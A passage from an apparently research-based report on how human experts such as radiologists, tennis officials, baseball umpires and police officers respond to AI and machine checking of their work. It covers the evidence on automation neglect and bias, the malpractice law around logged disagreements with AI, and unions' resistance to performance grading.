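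Suppose she has seen the shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%. Given what she already knows, the AI's warning is only 1.2 times as likely if pneumonia is present as if it is absent, so her estimate should rise to 44%. If she treats the warning as new evidence and again multiplies her odds by the square root of six, she reaches 62%. She has moved too far in this case, even though she generally gives the AI too little weight. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both mistakes.

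Automation neglect could result from overconfidence, since a radiologist who overrates her own reading will give too little weight to a better one. But she might also underrate the AI, and Agarwal and colleagues take no position on which is true. Only 16% of participants said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, and all had seen its output on 50 example patients before they began. The overall effects of AI looked much the same after the researchers corrected the radiologists' probabilities for miscalibration, so poor calibration alone doesn't explain why the AI failed to help.

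*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* found a fragile link in these data between good calibration and benefit from AI. The link also held among the 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without AI (p = 0.013), which makes it somewhat more credible. The paper also found that, among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more from AI.

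There is more direct evidence that confidence reduces the weight people give to AI, but it comes from laypeople. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Participants then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants 61%, but participants left their estimates unchanged in 79% of cases. Some of these decisions were reasonable, because the AI often agreed with them. But participants who were more confident in their judgement gave the AI's advice less weight, and the fitted weights (b = 0.51, d = 0.78) again showed automation neglect.

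The participants made their largest revisions when the AI contradicted an opinion they had stated with near certainty. Kovach and colleagues found suggestive signs of the same pattern in the radiologists' data when the AI's prediction was fairly confident. Someone who is truly 99% sure should barely revise that estimate after one contradiction from a fallible source, so these people may have stated more certainty than they felt. If so, a recorded probability may overstate how firmly an expert holds an opinion.

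### Automation bias

An expert who shows automation neglect on average can still accept a wrong output in a particular case, which is automation bias in the usual sense. The radiologist who counted the shadow twice would be making this error if the patient did not have pneumonia. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers often accepted wrong outputs.

Automation bias is harder to identify in a working hospital, where nobody has planted the wrong answers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found a fall in rejected lung-clot alerts, which could reflect either learning or automation bias. Their data on patients who were scanned again later offer some clues. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but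 treatment can also clear a clot between scans.

When radiologists rejected a clot that the AI reported, the same disagreement never appeared on the follow-up scan. This could mean that the AI's false alarms did not recur, or that radiologists later accepted its finding. Independent reviewers would have to examine the scans to tell these explanations apart.

### Tennis officials under review

The radiologists in these studies were responding to an opinion they had been shown, but an official whose calls a machine may later overturn has to decide first. The prospect of review may make the official more careful, more careless or more wary of a particular mistake. Tennis is a good setting for testing these effects because a ball lands either in or out. The Hawk-Eye camera system, which has an average error of 3.6 mm, also recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could use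 it to challenge calls.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's singles tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it, from the years around its introduction in 2006. They worked out the officials' original calls from what happened next in play and from records of challenges. For example, if Hawk-Eye recorded a first serve as in but the player served again, the officials must have called it out.

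Officials called more of the closest balls in when their calls were subject to review. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

The likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If an official wrongly calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the challenger normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after a reversal the chair umpire must decide whether the other player could have returned the ball, and then award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that decision too, which gives officials a particular reason to avoid mistaken "out" calls.

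Officials shifted toward making more mistaken "in" calls, even though these were more likely to be exposed. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. A simple wish to avoid being overruled therefore does not obviously explain the shift.

The officials also adjusted their calls within a match, calling more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call and fewer in after it overturned an "in" call. The reaction to an overturned "out" call was 8.9 points larger (p = 0.032), which is consistent with officials finding those reversals more unpleasant.

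Officials did not clearly become more or less accurate overall. The table gives unadjusted mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Without review | With review, original calls | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball out, called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball in, called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The fall from 13.9% to 12.5% may mean that officials took more care, but it could also be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the matches and shots, the reduction was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.8. There is no sign that officials relaxed because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes, though the hardest calls may be an exception. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%, perhaps because officials had too little time to do anything except lean towards calling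 the ball "in".

Tournaments did not adopt review at random, which leaves some doubt about the shift itself. The combined change in the two kinds of mistake near the line was 14.5 points in the full data (p = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the change was 10.2 points and, in that smaller sample, no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152). The study also can't show whether officials would have reacted the same way to a human reviewer.

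If the shift is real, an organisation can't predict the effect of a checking system by testing it on old decisions. Applying the correction rates from tennis to the calls made without review predicts that 10.2 mistakes per 100 would remain, but only 9.0 did. However, more of the remaining mistakes were mistaken "in" calls, so review could be worth less than expected if those did much more harm than other mistakes.

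Medical checks could create a similar incentive, because an AI used as an extra reader usually exposes misses but not false alarms. A doctor who dislikes being corrected could report more findings she is unsure about. Her measured miss rate would then fall even if she were no better at reading scans.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if he thinks it crossed the strike zone and a ball otherwise. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) then decides. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

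*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that the automated ball-strike (ABS) system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season. Players challenge only a few calls and choose the ones that look wrong, so this figure is not the umpires' error rate across all calls. Suppose an umpire calls 150 pitches and gets ten wrong, and players challenge four calls, two of them successfully. The overturn rate is 50%, but the umpire's error rate is 10 ÷ 150 = 6.7%, and eight wrong calls stand.

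The overturn rate also depends on who is challenging and when. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* covers 4,452 challenges up to June. Catchers succeeded in 59.4% of theirs, batters in 47.4% and pitchers in 34.8%. When a team still had both challenges, the overturn rate was 60.2% in the first inning and 36.3% in the ninth. Umpires presumably don't improve that much during a game, so players are probably more willing to gamble near the end, when an unused challenge is about to become worthless.

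For the same reason, a failed challenge doesn't show that the player was overconfident. A batter in the ninth inning may think he has only a one-in-three chance of winning the challenge and still be right to try. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026), a study of when players should challenge, notes that researchers cannot tell from players' past decisions whether they misjudged the pitch or made a mistake in deciding whether to challenge. Researchers who study radiologists have the same difficulty separating skill from caution.

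Measuring an umpire's true error rate requires an agreed strike zone and tracking data on every pitch, including unchallenged ones. In 2026 the system used a zone as wide as home plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height and measured over the middle of the plate. *Inside Baseball* (2026), which examines how the league developed the system, reports that earlier trials enforced a different zone from the rulebook's. In those trials, an umpire who followed the rulebook exactly would have made some "errors" by the machine's standard.

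Early evidence suggests that baseball umpires, like tennis officials, respond to being challenged. Almog and colleagues cite two studies of the 2026 season. Michopoulos and colleagues found that umpires can shift their threshold for calling a strike during a game when the pressure from challenges is lopsided. Lee and colleagues found brief changes in how umpires called borderline pitches after an overturned call and after a player's decision to challenge. If the changes are brief, umpires may be reacting to the last dispute rather than learning where the strike zone is.

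### Can correction improve calibration?

Experts who see where a machine disagreed with them get feedback they would otherwise lack. This could teach them how often they are wrong, but whether it does depends on which cases they hear about. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that umpires judge every pitch but get explicit feedback only on the calls players challenge. An umpire who judged himself by those calls alone would conclude he was wrong about half the time. A radiologist who hears only about the findings she missed has the same problem, because she doesn't learn how many of her doubtful reports were right.

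Telling people how accurate the AI is may not be enough to make them use it well. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how the AI had learned, how often it was right and how often it gave each answer. These participants revised their estimates much as the others did. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists how the AI had performed in earlier tests, but the radiologists still gave it too little weight.

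Feedback about outcomes may work better. Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbitrators which of the AI's warnings turned out to be cancer, which could help them learn when to believe it. Their arbitrators had trouble telling correct warnings from false ones, which suggests they have plenty to learn, though feedback won't help with a cancer that left no visible sign. In the Kenyan clinics, coaching changed how officers responded to alerts, but nobody measured their confidence.

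Feedback can also change behaviour without improving calibration. A tennis official who calls more balls in after a reversal has changed his threshold, but he may be no better at judging how likely he is to be wrong. To test whether feedback improves calibration, researchers would need to ask experts for probabilities on a random sample of cases, show them the outcomes, including for cases they got right, and test them on new cases. They would also need to measure accuracy separately, because an expert whose confidence stays at 90% while her accuracy rises from 75% to 85% has become better calibrated without learning how often she is wrong.

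## What are the legal consequences of a recorded disagreement?

A log showing that an AI found something and a radiologist dismissed it can help a patient who sues. In a 2025 experiment, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist if an AI had found what she missed. American law keeps some reviews of doctors' work out of court, but it doesn't keep out the patient's medical record. Experts disagree about whether an AI's marks are part of that record.

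Suppose an AI marks a possible nodule on a man's chest X-ray. The radiologist looks at the spot, decides it is a blood vessel and reports the X-ray as normal. The audit log records both findings. Eighteen months later the man learns he has lung cancer and sues.

The patient will have to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this harmed him. An error isn't enough, since competent radiologists also miss nodules. But the log of her disagreement with the AI makes it harder for her to argue that the nodule was too faint for anyone to notice.

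Radiologists have reason to worry about such cases. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of claims against radiologists involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% of claims in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025.

### What American law protects

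Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 exempts some documents from discovery so that hospitals can discuss their mistakes openly. It lets them report errors to patient safety organisations, which analyse the reports and suggest improvements.

The Act, part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, protects material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation and sends to it. It also protects the hospital's own deliberations within its system for collecting and analysing this information. A patient's lawyer cannot obtain protected material through discovery or use it in a civil trial, and state disciplinary bodies cannot use it as evidence. One of the few exceptions is that a court can allow the material in a criminal case after inspecting it privately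 and finding that it contains evidence of a crime.

The protection doesn't extend to the patient's medical record, other original records, or information that exists separately from the patient safety system. Sending a copy to a patient safety organisation doesn't make the original confidential. The man with lung cancer might therefore fare differently with each document:

| Record | Does the Act protect it? |
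|---|---|
| The X-ray and the signed report | No |
| The AI's mark, stored with the X-ray | Probably not |
| The log entry showing that the radiologist dismissed the mark | Depends on whether it exists outside the patient safety system |
| A quality committee's later analysis of the miss | Usually, if the committee works within that system |

Only the answer for the X-ray and report follows directly from the statute. The other answers are interpretations that a court could disagree with. States have their own peer-review laws, and the Act does not override those that give more protection.

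A federal appeals court considered the limits of the Act in 2024. Tara Loux, a doctor, had sued the Florida hospital group BayCare for discrimination after it dismissed her over surgical errors. She wanted to see its files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial court ordered BayCare to hand them over, partly because it also used the files for internal purposes such as risk management.

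Judge Brasher (2024), in *In re Baycare Medical Group, Inc*, wrote that the Act doesn't require a hospital to create or keep a document solely for reporting to a patient safety organisation. The appeals court told the trial court to reconsider whether the Act protected the files. The ruling helps hospitals that use one set of files for several kinds of safety work. But the case didn't involve AI, and the ruling concerned quality files and referral logs, not the medical record.

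Hospitals cannot use the Act to hide ordinary records, according to 2016 guidance from the US health department. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements* describes the practices that prompted the guidance. Some providers had kept patient records only in the protected system, and others had destroyed an original and then refused to release the remaining copy. A hospital that moved its AI results into the protected system to keep them from patients would risk the same criticism.

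### How Britain differs

British patients can ask for their health records under data-protection law, and the AI's finding would probably be among them. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, says that AI findings should go into both the image archive and the reporting system, along with a statement of the AI's sensitivity and specificity. It also says that radiologists remain legally responsible for interpreting the image whether or not they use AI.

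In England, a judge would normally decide the man's claim without a jury, so the American experiments on jurors are a poor guide to what would happen there.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published their experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes two groups of 652 and 682 people who read about a radiologist sued over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

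| Version of the story | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI found what the radiologist missed, support for the patient was higher than without AI, by 16.6 points in the brain-bleed story and 13.5 points in the cancer story. When the AI also missed it, the radiologist was not clearly better or worse off than without AI.

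Learning that half of the AI's positive results were wrong made jurors much more lenient in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the same information reduced support for the patient by only 5.6 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is nearly perfect, and that the error rates correct this. This explanation fits the result when the AI found the bleed, because a positive result that is wrong half the time gives the radiologist a reason to doubt it. It is less convincing when the AI missed the bleed, because an AI that is wrong in only 1% of negative results sounds very reliable, and jurors may have concluded that any bleed it missed was hard to see.

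Real error rates could help radiologists more than the 50% rate used in the experiment. A defence lawyer could point out that more than 99% of the AI's flags in the study by Topff and colleagues led to no confirmed miss. The patient's lawyer could reply that most of those flags were easy to dismiss and that the flag in this case wasn't.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein and colleagues, Nature Health, 2026), a follow-up experiment, tested whether the order of reading matters. The researchers gave 282 people a similar brain-bleed case in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. When she read the scan once, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9%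 when she read it twice, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

Jurors may have seen the second reading as a sign of care, but they could also have concluded that she had two chances to find the bleed and missed it both times. Researchers also need experts to record an opinion before seeing the AI's in order to measure the experts' own errors, so the practice serves both measurement and legal protection. It takes more time, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). The British draft would have the AI finish before the radiologist starts reading, though it recommends letting trainees form their own opinion first.

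Neither experiment can predict a verdict. Participants answered one question about a short story, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, deliberate and decide whether the mistake caused the harm. The difference between versions of the story is more informative than the percentages. Every story involved a miss, so the experiments don't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy.

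### Keep the AI's output, delete it or obey it

A hospital needs to keep the AI's output to count discrepancies or find out how often the AI was wrong, but the stored output may become evidence in a future lawsuit. Radiologists argued about this long before current AI, when computer-aided detection (CAD) software began marking suspicious spots on mammograms.

In *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*, Ridley describes a 2013 survey of 47 radiologists. Although 89% always used CAD for screening mammograms, 72% rarely or never archived its marks, and 81% worried that archived marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. Eliot Siegel and Jonathan Mezrich, who ran the survey, recommended keeping the marks and recording the software version. They warned that a court might treat deletion as spoliation, the destruction of evidence that should have been kept. Lawyers at Siegel's hospital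 and elsewhere had advised keeping any data that contributed to a diagnosis.

Leonard Berlin, the radiologist who wrote about error rates, recommended discarding the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). He compared them to informal chats with a colleague, which doctors don't file in the medical record. Siegel and Mezrich replied that radiologists bill for CAD but not for chats. The billing point is persuasive, but both sides were predicting what courts would do rather than describing a ruling.

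Siegel and Berlin also disagreed about whether a patient's lawyer could run newer software on an old mammogram to show that the cancer was visible. Siegel thought future software might well give a different answer and become an issue in court. Berlin thought no judge would allow it, because the law asks what a reasonable radiologist would have done at the time. His argument seems right about the standard of care, and it applies equally to audits that run today's AI on old scans. Such an audit might find a nodule the radiologist missed without showing that the radiologist was negligent.

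Professional advice is now more detailed but still leaves much to each hospital. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first guidance on managing imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The text put to the College's council recommends logging whether users accept, reject or override the AI's output, to help colleagues learn from one another. But it advises against storing the output permanently unless a qualified doctor has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. It leaves the retention period to each practice's policy and says it does not set a legal standard of care.

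These two recommendations are hard to combine. If the log says that the radiologist rejected a finding but the hospital has deleted the AI's image, nobody can later check who was right. The man's lawyer would know that the AI had flagged something, but the radiologist couldn't show that it had marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues found that the AI had often marked the wrong place when arbitrators overruled its correct recalls.

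Radiologists could avoid recorded disagreements by following every flag, and the mock-juror results give them some reason to do so. This would place a heavy burden on patients. In the Scottish GEMINI study, 1,290 more women would have had further tests. Radiologists' disagreements with the AI would also no longer provide any evidence about their judgement or the AI's.

Treatment decisions may create a similar incentive. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The legal experts who ran it concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

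Some radiologists may prefer not to record that they disagreed with the AI. *ECR*, Carey's report from the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, says that some people at a session on rejected AI findings worried that the record could be used against them. The radiologist Hugh Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases. If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist. Looking at trends is sensible for quality control, but it is not very reassuring for someone facing a lawsuit, because a lawsuit is about a single case.

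Recording confidence could add to the legal risk. If the radiologist had written that she was 60% sure the X-ray was normal, the man's lawyer would ask why she hadn't ordered a CT scan. If she had written 99%, the lawyer could call her overconfident, even if she was right on 99 of every 100 such X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues didn't test how jurors respond to recorded confidence, so the size of this added risk is unknown. But doctors who fear the risk may refuse to give the probabilities that a study of overconfidence needs.

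### Telling patients about past misses

A hospital that uses AI to check old scans can discover a missed disease before the patient knows anything is wrong. If the disease is still treatable, the patient needs to know quickly. But an audit of scans from five years ago will also identify patients who have since recovered or died, and others for whom nobody can tell whether the miss made a difference.

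English healthcare providers have a statutory duty of candour. If something unintended or unexpected happens during care and could cause at least moderate harm, an NHS hospital must tell the patient, explain what it knows and apologise. An AI flag alone would rarely trigger this duty, because most flags are false alarms. Radiologists would first need to review the case.

In the United States, the rules come from state law, accreditation standards and professional ethics. The federal Act doesn't stop a hospital from telling the man what his X-ray shows. The hospital could tell him that the nodule was visible and that the report failed to mention it, while keeping its committee's discussion confidential.

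A case in Ireland that didn't involve AI shows what can happen when patients aren't told about a disagreement. The national cervical screening programme, CervicalCheck, re-examined old smear tests from women who had later developed cervical cancer, and reviewers disagreed with the original results of more than 200 of them. Most of these women still hadn't been told when the story became public in 2018, after one of them, Vicky Phelan, settled a lawsuit against a laboratory and refused to keep the matter confidential. An official inquiry led by Gabriel Scally criticised how the programme had handled disclosure, and Ireland later passed a law requiring providers to disclose certain serious incidents.

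The revised smear results didn't prove that the original readers had been negligent, since even careful screening misses some disease. But many women learned of the reviews only during a public scandal, when it was hard to explain the difference between a missed case and negligence. A hospital planning to run AI on old scans could decide beforehand who will judge whether the AI's flags are real misses, and which of those it will disclose.

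## Who has resisted being measured, and on what grounds?

Baseball umpires and American police unions have fought systems that graded umpires and officers. The umpires bargained for changes but the grading continued, while Seattle's police department stopped using its grading software. Radiologists and pathologists have complained about workload, legal risk and peer review, but there is little evidence that they have organised against AI checks.

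### Radiologists and pathologists

No professional body in either field is known to have campaigned against using AI to find its members' errors. The American College of Radiology even recommends logging whether radiologists accept or reject an AI's output. But the hospitals and laboratories that have published results were willing to be checked, and we don't know how many others declined.

Surveys about ordinary audits, which don't use AI, suggest that many radiologists like to know how they are doing. *Radiologists' attitudes and use of mammography audit reports* describes a survey of 364 radiologists, 71% of whom responded. Most received regular reports on their own results, 87% found the reports valuable, and 75% felt the reports prompted them to improve. Those who didn't respond may have been less keen on the reports.

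Radiologists are less happy about grading one another. In RADPEER, they score colleagues' old reports. Respondents to a survey about the system, covered by Radiology Business, often said that radiologists underreported errors because they feared offending colleagues and wanted to avoid punitive measures. This is a quiet form of resistance, since a reviewer can avoid conflict by scoring a doubtful report as correct, without refusing to take part.

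In another survey, reported by Health Imaging, about 45% of radiologists were dissatisfied with their peer review programme, and nearly all of those said they learned too little from it. They were objecting to useless measurement rather than to being measured. But the survey received only 547 usable responses from more than 17,000 invitations, so the percentage may not represent the profession.

Doctors sometimes skip checks or stop doing them. Reviewers in O'Keeffe and colleagues' Canadian pilot skipped about a quarter of their cases, and one British hospital in the Articulate Pro study soon stopped recording pathologists' first opinions because it took too long. A department that disliked being checked might also have stopped, so stopping alone doesn't show whether doctors objected to being measured.

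Surveys about AI in general don't show whether experts object to being measured either. The European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI* included 276 radiologists who had used an AI tool in practice, and 75.7% of those using one for diagnosis considered it generally reliable. But a radiologist who likes having software help her read scans may still object if it counts her mistakes. The best-documented worry about records of mistakes is that they will help patients sue.

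### The umpires' grievance against QuesTec

In 2001 Major League Baseball signed a five-year contract with QuesTec, a company whose cameras measured whether each pitch crossed the strike zone. Sports Illustrated's *Man vs. Machine* (2003) reports that after a game, the plate umpire received a CD comparing his calls with the machine's. The league had bought the system as a training aid, but it also wanted umpires to agree with QuesTec on at least 90% of pitches. An umpire who scored lower could lose the chance to work postseason games, and perhaps his job.

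The league had already used computer scores against an individual. ESPN reported in 2002 on a dispute over an umpire named Hirschbeck, in which a league executive cited a high percentage of missed calls in one game. The union tried to file a grievance, and the league replied that the matter wasn't subject to arbitration. The dispute was also about how Hirschbeck ran his crew.

In March 2003, 47 of the 68 umpires declared that they had no confidence in QuesTec, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Umps, players agree* (2003). They also filed a grievance, arguing that the system wasn't a "reasonable means to assess" their work. They said its results depended too much on its operator and so varied from park to park, and that it forced them to call what they thought the machine would record instead of what they saw.

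The league denied that results varied significantly between parks and said it wouldn't penalise tiny differences. But the worry about operators was reasonable, because QuesTec paid them $100 a game and asked for solid baseball knowledge and computer literacy, but not umpiring experience.

Even a modest measurement error matters when there is a pass mark. Suppose an umpire is right on 93% of pitches and the machine misjudges 5%, with no connection between their mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

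(0.93 × 0.95) + (0.07 × 0.05) = 0.887

The umpire would score 88.7% and fall below the standard, although his true accuracy was above it.

The complaint that umpires called pitches to satisfy the machine is harder to assess. Curt Schilling, a pitcher who smashed one of the QuesTec cameras after a loss, said umpires had told catchers that they couldn't call certain strikes because of the machine. If those pitches were outside the official zone, the system was working as intended, because the league wanted umpires to give up their personal strike zones. But only ten ballparks had the system, and players believed that the same umpire called a different zone elsewhere.

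Baseball Prospectus disputed this belief and accused the umpires' representatives of using false statistics. Schilling did allow more earned runs per nine innings in Phoenix, where QuesTec was in use, than on the road (4.39 versus 1.96). This is weak evidence because it covers one pitcher for about two months, and ballparks differ in other ways.

The two sides settled in December 2004 as part of a new labour contract. Blum (2004) reports in *Three more umpires regain jobs* that the league agreed that if QuesTec rated an umpire below standard, supervisors would evaluate him by watching video and attending games. A low score no longer counted as proof of poor work.

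The union's lawyer said that every umpire met the standard after a supervisor adjusted that season's scores. Some umpires may have failed unfairly on the raw scores, or the supervisor may have been lenient. Baseball-Reference says the league phased out QuesTec in 2008, but more accurate tracking systems followed, so umpires continued to be measured.

The grading later became stricter, with the union's agreement. For about two decades, the league gave umpires two inches of leeway around the edges of the strike zone. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025) reports that a new labour agreement reduced this to three-quarters of an inch. Newsday reports that the agreement was the fifth five-year contract in a row without a labour dispute. By then the umpires had worked under computer grading for more than 20 years. The share of correct calls had risen from under 84% in 2016 to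 just over 88% in early 2025. Grading may have helped, but there was no ungraded group of umpires for comparison.

### When the crowd can see the mistake

Baseball's umpires were more receptive to a machine that called every pitch than to the challenge system introduced in 2026, according to Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner (Abdón Ibarra, 2025, *Rob Manfred*). Manfred explained that with full automation, "nobody knows what he [the umpire] would have called". A successful challenge shows everyone in the stadium that the umpire was wrong.

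If Manfred is right, the umpires would rather have given up these decisions than have a machine publicly correct them. Under full automation the umpire makes no call, so there is no discrepancy between umpire and machine to count. But Manfred was describing the views of the people he negotiates with, and the union didn't say this itself. The umpires also agreed to the challenge system.

Since then the complaints have been private. Two weeks into the season, Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) relayed a journalist's account that some umpires resented a "near-impossible standard". FanSided's *MLB fans shouldn't feel sorry for umpires complaining about the ABS system* adds that they meant the standard fans held them to, and that the league and the union discouraged them from discussing it publicly.

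The umpires have a point about how the system makes them look, because it reviews only the calls that players choose to dispute. Blum reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the season and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, about 2.3 a game. By the league's own figure, 93.5% of all ball and strike calls in the first two weeks were correct, up from 92.7% at the same stage in 2025.

### Body-camera software in Seattle

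American police officers record far more video than their supervisors can watch. Truleo, a Chicago company, sells software that transcribes the audio and flags language such as insults, threats and swearing. It also credits officers for explaining what they are doing. The software measures conduct, so a flag doesn't show that an officer misjudged a situation, but the dispute over it is relevant here because the software reviews work that had mostly gone unchecked. Truleo's co-founder said that police in Vallejo, California, reviewed less than 1% of their footage, according to Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023).

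Seattle's police department began using Truleo's software in 2021. The president of the police union, Mike Solan, accused the department of "spying" on officers by using it without telling them, according to Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023). He argued that the department should have negotiated with the union first because the software changed working conditions. He also shared the American Civil Liberties Union's concern about the privacy of people who deal with the police. Truleo's chief executive replied that the software separates officers' speech from civilians' and focuses on the officers.

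The contract ended in circumstances that made people suspicious. Carter, in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, gives most of the dates, all from early 2023:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The department renews the contract for two years, at $400,000 |
| 23 January | A police car hits and kills Jaahnavi Kandula, a student. The union's vice president, Daniel Auderer, laughs about her death on the phone to Solan, and his body camera records him |
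| 30 January | Axios publishes an article about Truleo that mentions Seattle |
| 3 February | GeekWire publishes an article about Seattle's use of the software |
| 7 February | The department cancels the contract |

Solan said the department ended the contract the day he complained to the police chief, according to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023). The software could have flagged the phone call, because it attached a "risk" label to recordings containing certain words, including "dead". A member of a civilian oversight commission called the timing suspicious.

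But the articles could also explain the timing, because they appeared in the week before the cancellation and would have angered the union regardless of the phone call. Open Vallejo also reports that Auderer didn't know the software might flag his comments. The department gave several reasons for cancelling, including the reaction to the articles, the union's complaint to a labour board and the city council's apparent lack of interest. The union leaders may have wanted to protect themselves, but nobody has shown that they did. Cancelling the contract also didn't keep the recording secret, because a department employee found it during routine work.

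Solan later said he wasn't opposed to Truleo itself but wanted the union contract to settle how the department could use it. Bargaining could have led to an agreement like the umpires'. The city council set aside $250,000 for the software in November 2023, but the department still hadn't resumed using it by September 2024, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

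Vallejo also cancelled its contract under union pressure. But ProPublica reported in early 2024 that about 30 departments still used the software, including one in New Jersey that the state had taken over after a police killing.

The software seems to change how officers behave. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials in two large police agencies. In one, which was under a court-supervised reform agreement, officers had fewer encounters that the software rated substandard. In the other, which had no outside oversight, officers had more encounters that it rated highly professional. In Aurora, Colorado, incidents of swearing, insults and threats fell by 57% among 220 officers, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. Aurora had let its $250,000 contract expire before the results came out. A city can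 drop a product for many reasons, so this isn't evidence that officers resisted it.

The researcher who led the trials told NHPR that he was surprised by how open officers were to the software. Some had misgivings, while others liked its impartiality. Some also admitted to adjusting what they did to earn points. The software rewarded any explanation longer than 25 words, whether or not it was any good. The umpires had similarly complained about calling pitches to match QuesTec. This is a fair objection to treating a higher score as proof of better work, although a driver may benefit from an explanation even if the officer gives it only for the points.

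### Which objections does the evidence support?

People who object to being measured often have something to lose, but we can infer little from this about how good they are at their jobs. An accurate umpire and a careless one both have reason to oppose an unreliable score that could keep them from working in the postseason. It makes more sense to judge each objection on its merits.

Some people have resisted being measured because they feared discipline. This fear was justified in baseball, where scores affected jobs. Some radiologists thought their colleagues underreported errors out of the same fear, and if they were right, it also damages the data. Unions have often responded by trying to limit what employers can do with the results. Philadelphia police policy, for example, bars supervisors from disciplining officers based on spot checks of video. ProPublica reports that, according to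 the former head of the city's civilian oversight body, the union pushed for this rule. The former head thought the restriction was worse than not requiring supervisors to use the video at all.

Seattle's current police contract, the City of Seattle's *Agreement*, has a narrower rule. If an officer gives a statement before watching the video and the statement conflicts with other evidence, the city can't punish the officer for the discrepancy unless it proves the officer intended to deceive. The contract cites the limits of human attention and memory as the reason. The rule sensibly distinguishes mistakes from lies, and it doesn't prevent anyone from counting the mistakes.

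The same contract keeps officers' names out of reports and audits by the city's police oversight bodies, though public-records law can still require the city to release the names. This protects officers from public shaming, but readers of an audit can't tell whether one officer accounts for most of the problems. Truleo's co-founder says most departments that use its software go further and keep the findings themselves private, under pressure from unions and their own management. As a result, the public can't tell whether the software is accurate or whether the department acts on what it finds.

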